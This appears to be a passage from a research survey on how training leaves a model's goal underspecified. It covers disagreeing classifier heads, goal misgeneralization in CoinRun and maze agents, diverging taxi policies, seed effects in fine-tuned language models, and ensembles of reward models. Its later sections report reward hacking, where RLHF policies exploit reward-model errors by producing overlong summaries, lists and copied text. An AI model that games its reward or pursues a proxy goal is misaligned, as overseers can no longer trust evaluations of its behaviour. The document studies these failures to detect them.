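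Developers could also repeat the training with labeled data that distinguish between the possible goals, such as levels with the coin in random places. If the agents still disagree just as easily, the disagreement probably comes from the training method. Lee and colleagues expect DivDis heads to agree when only one rule fits the labeled data. In their experiments with digits paired with vehicles, DivDis and ordinary training reached similar accuracy once enough labeled pairs broke the correlation. But they measured only the selected head's accuracy, which doesn't show whether the other head agreed with it.

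### Inspecting what the models use

A single training image can sometimes show people how two heads differ. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's answer. On a training image of a digit next to a vehicle, two DivDis heads gave the same label, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other.

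It is easiest to tell which feature a head uses when the features are in different places. Color and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heat map could look the same whether a head uses color or shape. A contrastive test that changes only the color would be more informative. Some of the rules that heads learn may also mean little to a person. Teney and colleagues trained three models to answer questions about photographs and found that the models gave the same answers to most questions while relying on different visual clues. They note that a model's understanding of a task may be incomprehensible to humans.

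### Dependence on the unlabeled data and the pretrained model

Benoit and colleagues ran an independent test of DivDis and D-BAT, assuming that someone could always pick the best head. On images that paired digits with vehicles, each method again did best at the mix rate its loss is designed for, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Adjusting $\alpha$ or adding heads didn't restore the lost accuracy.

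The content of the unlabeled data matters as well as the mix rate. Pagliardini and colleagues found that D-BAT's accuracy on vehicles fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when they replaced the unlabeled cars and trucks with other subjects, such as frogs and cats. But on the colored digits, using different digits in the unlabeled data made almost no difference.

The choice of pretrained model had a similarly large effect. Benoit and colleagues compared several architectures and pretraining methods on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in different styles. Switching from the best model to the second best lowered performance by 10 to 20 percentage points. No model was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet didn't reliably predict which would do well. Training three, four or five heads instead of two gave no meaningful improvement, and DivDis got worse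 with 64 heads.

The best architecture can depend on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task from CIFAR-10 in which two unintended rules matched the correct one throughout training. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one of these rules, and a ResNet-18 the other. The team then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabeled images. In each set, one unintended rule always contradicted the correct rule, and the other matched it on half the images.

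| Unlabeled images always contradict the rule favored by | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%. A developer who tried only ResNet-18 with the first set of images would have found almost no trace of the correct rule, although the same method found it with the other network. So when such a search finds no alternative, repeating it with another architecture and another source of unlabeled data will probably help more than adding heads.

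## Testing agents: different goals or different competence

A classifier gives one answer for each input, but an agent takes a long series of actions, so two agents can differ at almost every step without having different goals. For example, an open grid of 10 by 10 squares has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners. Two agents that take different shortest paths to a coin in the far corner will often make different moves. After their first different move, they are on different squares and no longer have the same input.

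Agents can also act differently because one fails at a task both pursue. For example, it may not be able to jump high enough to reach the coin. A high disagreement rate can therefore come from different routes, different skill or different goals. Testers have to compare what the actions achieve to tell which it is.

### Scoring every policy under every goal

A test for different goals has four steps:

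1. List the candidate goals, such as "reach the coin" and "go right".
2. Build distinguishing environments, where doing well on one goal can mean doing badly on another.
3. Score every policy under every goal in those environments, including goals that earned no reward in training.
4. Check that each policy is still competent there.

For the second step, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply a definition. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The level is distinguishing if some policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for the unintended goal, or *proxy goal*, satisfies

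$$\max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\tilde\pi;\theta) > C,$$

where $C$ is a chosen margin. The definition requires only that *some* proxy-optimal policy do badly. Another one might still do well by luck, as when an agent that goes right bumps into a coin lying on its path. A good test level therefore has an easy route to the right that misses the coin.

Raw rewards under different goals are hard to compare, so it helps to put them on a common scale:

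$$s_R(\pi) = \frac{V^R(\pi) - V^R(\text{random})}{\max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi') - V^R(\text{random})}.$$

An agent that acts at random scores 0, and the best possible agent scores 1. The scores below are invented.

| Policy | Ordinary levels | Altered levels, "reach the coin" | Altered levels, "go right" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Seeks the coin |
| B | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.95 | Goes right |
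| C | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Can't cope with the altered levels, or has an unlisted goal |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Is less competent everywhere |

Only A and B are good evidence of an open goal. D shouldn't be in the comparison because it doesn't fit the training data as well as the others. C is the difficult case, and Shah and colleagues suggest a way to investigate it. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in a new setting if it can learn to do the task well there much faster than an untrained model could. A tester could briefly train a copy of C on the altered levels. If the copy quickly learns to collect the coin, C probably had the necessary skills and was using them for something else.

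A score well below 0 under the intended goal can also be a sign of competence. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. At test time, they gave it a partner that always went in the wrong order. The agent skillfully followed this partner around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, though acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The same agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. Its reward was poor in both tests, but it pursued an identifiable goal, following its partner, only in the test where the partner went in the wrong order.

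An agent can get an intermediate score because it combines two goals, not because its skills are weak. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available to protect them. An agent trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters nearby. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields, so it collected fewer apples. It didn't ignore apples, so its goal was somewhere between "shields always" and "shields only when there are monsters". Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on longer games picked up shields about as often as a random agent.

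Langosco and colleagues also tested whether a path looks goal-directed at all. They calculated the probability of a path $\tau$ under two explanations:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first averages over goals $R$, which are the squares an agent might be trying to reach. The second averages over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules that react to whatever is directly ahead. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. On a 20-by-20 grid, the probability that a path came from an agent was 99.99% for one that headed efficiently for the goal's old location and 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. But Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths with hand-written rules, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

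### The CoinRun results

In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Moving the coin in just 2% of these levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and larger shares improved it further.

The researchers separately counted failures of competence, in which an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. They measured these failures on the training levels, so the results don't show how much skill the agents lost on the altered ones. But an agent counted as pursuing the wrong goal only if it reached the end of an altered level, which takes skill.

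The number of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent that goes right will hit some of them by accident. In the later study *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels. This need not mean that it had partly learned to prefer coins. A crude policy that randomly alternated between running right, jumping right and moving down and right scored only 3.63 percentage points less, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often agents hit it by accident. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this estimate predicts, even when the coin had always been at the wall in training, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

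Moving the coin doesn't show whether an agent has learned to go right or to go to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent with a wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right, through the wall, every time. The agent also had a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. A tester who compared several agents' critics to learn about the agents' goals could easily be wrong about what the agents would do.

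### When distinguishing levels are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined how rare distinguishing levels have to be before ordinary training produces the wrong goal. They built three maze games in which a mouse could pursue either an intended goal or a proxy. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and tried 0% and 100%.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed for ordinary training to work |
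|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The amount of training also matters. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish game were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps.

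A theorem in the study shows why a few levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy may not be enough. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere may lose so little reward that it still counts as good, just as a slightly less accurate model can fall within the tolerance of a Rashomon set. With rewards between 0 and 1, training can return such a policy whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the amount by which training falls short of the best possible average reward.

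Abdel Sadek and colleagues followed the procedure above closely, measuring each policy's intended reward on 256 distinguishing levels, its proxy reward on such levels, and its intended reward on ordinary levels. In the two cheese games, every training method produced agents that did well on ordinary levels. Where agents missed the cheese in distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish instead, so incompetence doesn't explain their low intended reward. In the keys game, the researchers counted how many keys the mouse was carrying. No distinguishing level had more than three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys had collected keys it couldn't use.

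Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests were an exception. The competence check also showed that they did worse on levels where keys were scarce. Without that check, their low reward on those levels could look like evidence of another goal.

The study's main proposal is to train on levels where the agent has high *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method finds distinguishing levels without anyone naming the proxy. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. But the method needs a reliable reward on those levels and a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the keys game, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training because its estimates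 were poor.

### Whether the seeds disagreed

Langosco and colleagues found consistent behavior across seeds, so an ensemble of their agents would probably have agreed, which would have looked reassuring, though they don't report results for individual seeds. Agreement is less clear in the minimax-regret study, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report averages over seeds with standard errors, and an average can hide a split between agents that always get the cheese and agents that never do. With eight seeds, an even split between scores of 0 and 1 would give a standard error of about 0.19, while eight agents that all scored close to 0.5 would give one near 0. Each agent's score would show any split directly.

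The dish game would be a good place to look for one. In the main experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues favored the dish by including six copies of its position in the mouse's input and only one of the cheese's. Reducing the six copies to one made ordinary training noticeably less prone to produce the wrong goal. With one copy each and no distinguishing levels in training, nothing in the data or the input favors either object. Some seeds might then produce agents that seek the cheese and others agents that seek the dish, or every agent might go to whichever is nearer.

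*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that agents trained with different seeds can behave differently. It uses a simplified version of the maze game in which agents learn to reach a yellow line and then have to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

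They measured preference and competence separately for each agent. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, because a trained agent took about 4 and a random one about 96. Preference was the share of mazes in which an agent reached one object before the other. They treated a share of 80% as a full preference, because an agent heading for a visible line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time.

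Most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several were just as competent but had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the green line and others the yellow gem, and most remained competent. A tester who used only the red line would have found near agreement and missed this existing difference.

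The likely cause is the way computers store color. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A green line looks like the yellow training line in the green channel but is dark in the red channel, where the yellow gem is bright. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel chose the green line, and those that had used the red channel chose the gem.

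To test this idea, the researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variance in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The channel therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what had looked like a preference for color over shape.

To look for rare behavior, the researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. One agent was highly competent but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and no other competent agent did. Another did worse than random when both objects were lines visible in only a single channel. The first agent is an outlier in its goal and the second in its competence, but a plain disagreement rate would not distinguish them. If one seed in 512 produces a given goal, an ensemble of ten agents has a 2% chance of including an agent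 with that goal. A 95% chance would require about 1,500 agents.

### A taxi that runs out of competence

Agents can also behave identically on one task and very differently on a longer one. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) reports this for a simulated taxi that has to take passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. The taxi can drive in four directions, pick up passengers and drop them off. The first passenger's location and destination are fixed, and those of later passengers are random.

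The researchers first computed a policy that always completes five jobs and recorded its action in every state of the five-job task. They then trained 100 neural networks, each with a different seed, to copy those actions, a method called *behavioral cloning*. All 100 networks had exactly the same training data, unlike agents that explore for themselves.

Comparing such policies by watching them drive is unreliable because the passengers are random. A policy that usually fails may succeed on one drive, and two policies with the same success rate may fail in different situations. Gross and colleagues instead used *model checking*, which covers every possible drive. It works on a *Markov chain*, a map of the states a system can reach and the probability of moving from each one to the next. They built and compared the chains as follows:

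1. Start with the first state, which includes the taxi's position, its fuel and the details of the first job.
2. Give this state to the policy and record its action.
3. Use the rules of the simulation to find every state that could follow, with its probability.
4. Repeat this for each new state, skipping states that are already in the chain or that don't matter for completing the jobs.
5. When no new states remain, compare the chains. Two policies behave identically on the task if their chains have the same states and the same probabilities.

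The chain also gives the exact probability of success. For a policy $\pi$, the probability $p(s)$ of completing the jobs from state $s$ satisfies

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\, p(s'),$$

where $T(s, \pi(s), s')$ is the probability that the policy's action leads to state $s'$. The value of $p$ is 1 once the jobs are complete and 0 wherever success has become impossible.

For example, suppose the last passenger is equally likely to appear at any of four places, and a policy can serve three of them but runs out of fuel on the way to the fourth. Its probability of success at that point is $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. A policy that fails at a different place would also score 0.75 but have a different chain.

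The 100 policies fell into ten groups, with identical chains within each group. The 82 policies in the largest group all completed five jobs with probability 1, while those in the other groups failed at least some of the time. Gross and colleagues then ranked the inputs of each of the 82 policies by how strongly a small change in the input would affect the output. Some policies, for instance, were more sensitive to fuel than to the taxi's horizontal position, while others were more sensitive to the position.

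They took five policies with different rankings and gave them longer tasks. The table shows each policy's probability of completing every job.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
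| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With seven jobs, one policy always succeeds, two never do, and the other two succeed 17.6% and 94% of the time. The original expert policy still completes all ten. One probable cause of the failures is that each state includes the number of jobs already done. The training data covered only the five-job task, so a longer task includes job counts that the networks had never had to act on.

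This is a difference in competence. Every number in the table measures success at the same goal, and a score of 0 shows that a policy failed at that goal, not that it pursues another. All five policies completed a sixth job at least half the time, so the goal "do five jobs and then stop" doesn't explain the results, though it would also fit the training data. To find a difference in goals, a tester would need to see what the taxi does when it fails. Running out of fuel while driving in circles would mean it got lost. A different goal would be more plausible if it reliably drove to the same corner and waited there with a full tank.

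The five policies' combined actions also suggest that the policies made mistakes in different places rather than pursued different goals. Gross and colleagues combined the policies by allowing, in each state, any action that at least one of them chose. Each policy made mistakes, but someone who always picked the right action from those allowed could complete all ten jobs with certainty.

Gross and colleagues attribute the divergence to the policies' internal differences. This is plausible but needs a control, because they don't compare policies with the same ranking, which might have diverged just as much. The rankings are also uncertain evidence of how the policies drive, since every policy they list was most sensitive to a flag for whether the episode is over, and that flag presumably never changes while the taxi is working.

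Exact comparison is practical only when the simulation is small and its rules are known. The full taxi task had 72,064 states. For larger environments, testers have to estimate success from a sample of runs and can't establish that two policies always behave identically.

### Language models

A language model can also competently pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as $j + o - 6$. The examples fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer". An expression with no unknowns distinguishes these goals. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" and then answered correctly. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns properly, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the pointless question. But the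 experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show whether retraining would have produced a different goal.

Few experiments repeat the same fine-tuning with several seeds and then measure values or goals in unfamiliar settings. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The study fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and measured the spread in *cognitive biases*, which are systematic errors of judgment. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of that spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. The study also combined the seeds by majority vote, which hides a single seed that differs from the other two, and it measured biases rather than goals.

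The experiments in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) come closer to measuring values. Researchers fine-tuned each base model five times on each dataset, changing only the seed, and then gave the models harmful requests from a benchmark. The largest difference between seeds was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful than its base model, so the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

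A harmfulness score doesn't separate goals from competence either. A model may help with a dangerous request because it no longer recognizes the danger, or it may recognize the danger and help anyway. A tester could ask each model whether the request is harmful and compare its answer with its behavior. Repeating fine-tuning with different random seeds also changes accuracy on ordinary language tasks, as *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows with five seeds, so some differences in measured values may result from differences in skill.

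The most detailed recent measurements of how values generalize come from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They fine-tuned models on one value at a time, using 49 values from the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They then tested each model on 66 values in 11,188 scenarios, where it had to choose between two actions that different values support. If a model's actions supported a value at a rate $a$ before fine-tuning and $a'$ after it, the effect was

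$$G = \begin{cases} (a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\ (a'-a)/a & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives $G = 0.5$, since it closes half the remaining gap.

Their main analysis compares four base models and two training methods rather than repeated seeds, so it can't show how much an effect would change if someone ran the same fine-tuning again. Even a small difference between seeds could matter. If one seed raised the rate from 0.6 to 0.78 and another raised it to 0.82, $G$ would be 0.45 for the first and 0.55 for the second. Liu and colleagues found that the models' internal representations related the values to each other similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between models. Models with such similar representations might also generalize alike, but the correlation doesn't measure how they act.

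Researchers could use the same scenarios in a proper seed experiment by fine-tuning one base model on honesty ten times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the effects on the other values. Suppose all ten models were equally honest on familiar prompts and could identify which action each value supports, but some consistently put loyalty above fairness and others did the reverse. The fine-tuning data would then have left that priority open.

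## Comparing reward models trained on the same preferences

Developers often set a language model's goals indirectly, by asking people which of two answers they prefer, training a *reward model* to predict these preferences, and using its scores to train the language model or select its answers. If the preferences leave the goal open, reward models trained on them may reward different things, and the language model will learn whatever its reward model rewards. Comparing several reward models can reveal this before any language model is trained on their scores. The comparison is difficult because two reward models can give very different scores while ranking answers identically.

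### From preferences to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it converts the scores $r$ into the probability that a person prefers $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the model gives a 73% probability that the person chose the first. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

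Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, every reward model $r$ therefore belongs to a family of equivalent models

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ can depend on the prompt but not on the answer. One model might add 100 to every answer about cooking and subtract 20 from every answer about tax law. It would still rank the answers to each question in the same order, so the offsets are no evidence of a different goal.

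### Differences that change the best policy

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) provides a general test of whether such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts, give the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy.

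They apply this test to agents that act over many steps. Suppose people compare complete runs of an agent, making errors in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Even unlimited comparisons leave two things open. One is *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole run these terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state $s_0$. If $\Phi$ is the same for all starting states, every run's total shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. The offset $C(x)$ works in the same way, with the prompt as the starting state. It can differ between prompts because people only compare answers to the same prompt.

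The comparisons also don't determine the reward for anything the agent can't reach in the training environment. This is harmless until the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues note that if the agent can reach very different states in the new environment, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

An expert's demonstrations can leave the reward even less determined. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 4 have the same average as rewards of 8 and 0, so the expert would act the same way under either. But if the first outcome has a probability of 90% in a new environment, the averages become 4 and 7.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be essentially arbitrary wherever the probabilities have changed.

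For a language model, the whole answer can count as one action. Developers use the scores in two main ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the language model, here called the policy $\pi$, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. Changes to the scores affect these uses differently.

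| Change to the scores | Preference probabilities | Best-of-n choice | RLHF with a fixed λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every answer to a prompt | Same | Same | Same |
| Double every score | More extreme | Same | Same as halving λ |
| Change the gaps but keep the order | Different | Same | Different |
| Swap the order of two answers | Different | Can differ | Different |

Two reward models disagree about which of two answers is better only if they rank them in opposite orders. Doubling a model's scores keeps its preferences the same, but it still matters in RLHF because it lets the policy move further from its starting point.

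### Putting scores on a common scale

Offsets become a problem when developers combine reward models. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 3. A cautious developer might use the lower of the two scores for each answer. If the first model's scores are all 10 points lower, the minimum favors A. If the second model's scores are 10 points lower instead, it favors B. In both cases, the arbitrary offset determines which model's scores are used. The mean favors B by one point either way, because the offset shifts both answers' means equally.

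Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of the offset during training by adding a small penalty,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. With $\eta = 0.01$, their value for a dialogue task, scores of 102 and 101 have a penalty of about 412, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have none.

For models that are already trained, a tester can take each model's score for an answer and subtract that model's average score over a fixed set of answers to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that if the tester subtracted only one overall average per model, offsets specific to a prompt would remain and count as disagreement.

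Choosing how to scale the scores is harder. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a larger gap between two answers' scores means more confidence in the preference. Raising the gap from 1 to 2 raises the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred from 73% to 88%. Dividing each model's scores by their spread makes the models easier to compare but discards this information about confidence. Some newer reward models predict both a score and its uncertainty, and for them the scale is arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying all the scores and standard deviations by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. They fix the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

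The simplest comparison avoids both problems by using only the order of the answers. A tester can count how often two models rank the same answer first, or calculate the rank correlation between their scores for answers to the same prompt.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

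Two of the tasks, TL;DR and Helpfulness, used human preferences. In TL;DR, the model summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. In the third task, XSum/NLI, it writes news summaries that must be consistent with the article. The reward models for XSum/NLI learned from labels on individual examples, so they had no free offset.

Held-out accuracy barely varied within each group of 25. On XSum/NLI it averaged between 86.7% and 91.3%, depending on size, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. For the other two tasks, the table also shows how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

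| Task and size | Held-out accuracy (standard deviation) | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 57.9% | 41.3% |
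| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers 55% to 61% of the time. The disagreement persisted in larger models. An ensemble made only by repeating the fine-tuning would have missed much of it, as in Yang and Park's experiments with small language models.

However, these figures probably overstate the difference in goals. Sixteen answers from one language model may include several that are almost equally good, and a tiny difference in scores can change which comes first. The scores are more informative. For the largest TL;DR models, a random answer scored 0.67 on average. The best of 16 answers scored 2.45 under the reward model used to choose it, 2.26 under other models with the same pretraining, and 2.02 under models with different pretraining. The improvement over a random answer was thus about three quarters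 as large under models with different pretraining as under the model used to choose the answer.

Some gap would appear even if every model had the same goal, since a model tends to pick answers that its own errors favor. But this alone doesn't explain why models with a different pretraining seed rated the chosen answers lower than models with the same seed. The pretraining seed evidently affected what the models rewarded, although they still rewarded mostly the same things.

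RLHF increased the disagreement. During training on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries per post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training continued, especially when the penalty $\lambda$ was small and the reward models had different pretraining. Part of the fall may have occurred because training made the policy's summaries more alike, which would make them harder to rank even for models with the same goal.

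### What the ensembles improved

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should stop a policy from exploiting any one model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. They combined the scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last method penalizes answers the models disagree about.

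A larger T5 reward model judged the summaries. With the largest TL;DR models and best-of-64 sampling, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat one from the initial policy 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the mean score of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, and to 90.0% when the pretraining seeds differed.

The advantage was larger under heavy optimization. This table shows the judge's average score after RLHF on Helpfulness with the smallest reward models.

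| Penalty λ | Single reward model | Mean, different fine-tuning seeds | Mean, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

A weaker penalty lets the policy optimize more freely for the reward model's score. With a single reward model, the judge's score fell below zero. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. Varying the pretraining seeds made the drop much smaller, but the judge's score still fell from 1.75 to 1.22.

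The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge which answers were better. Its judgments confirmed that ensembles did better than single models but showed more reward hacking than the T5 judge's had.

How the scores were combined mattered much less than which members were chosen. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. More cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller TL;DR models, but the minimum was generally worse. Afrin and Shihab also found that no other rule they tried selected clearly better answers than the mean when five reward models chose among 32 answers to school math problems. However, the policy in their test solved only 3% of the problems, which made differences hard to detect.

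### Errors that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the policies' outputs and identified five changes that the ensembles did not prevent. The table shows the results for ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models that had different pretraining seeds.

| Task | After RLHF with the ensemble | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Roughly 50% of answers contained lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers did |
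| TL;DR | Summaries were about twice as long | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| TL;DR | The overlap with the original post doubled | People slightly preferred more copying |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries became shorter | No preference pairs |
| XSum/NLI | Fewer summaries contained numbers | No preference pairs |

The models may have learned to favor length and copying from slight tendencies in the data, which RLHF then amplified. Their preference for lists is more puzzling because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Three of the five reward models, used alone, also led to lists in about half of the answers. The other two seem to have favored lists less strongly, but the average of all five still favored them.

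In the factuality task, a short summary without numbers makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to contradict the article. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models, though trained separately, allowed this strategy, which would explain why ensembles helped little on that task.

These problems were found by looking for large changes in the outputs, so others may have gone unnoticed. A contrastive test could check for a suspected problem, for example by having every reward model score the same content as prose and as a list. If all the models score the list higher, people still have to decide whether it is better.

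### Why the models agreed far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how reward models extrapolate. An ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in its training data, but it tends to be too confident about inputs far from that data. RLHF pushes a policy toward such inputs because high scores are available there. If all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, they will all give the result a high score.

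Even a penalty on disagreement may not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose people compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and slightly preferred longer ones. Five reward models trained on these comparisons learned that ten extra words add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points. If a policy then writes 100 words instead of 40, its score rises by 4.8 to 7.2 points, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.95. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean as a penalty still leaves a gain of about 5 points. The models disagree more than they did at 40 words, but all five score the overlong summary higher.

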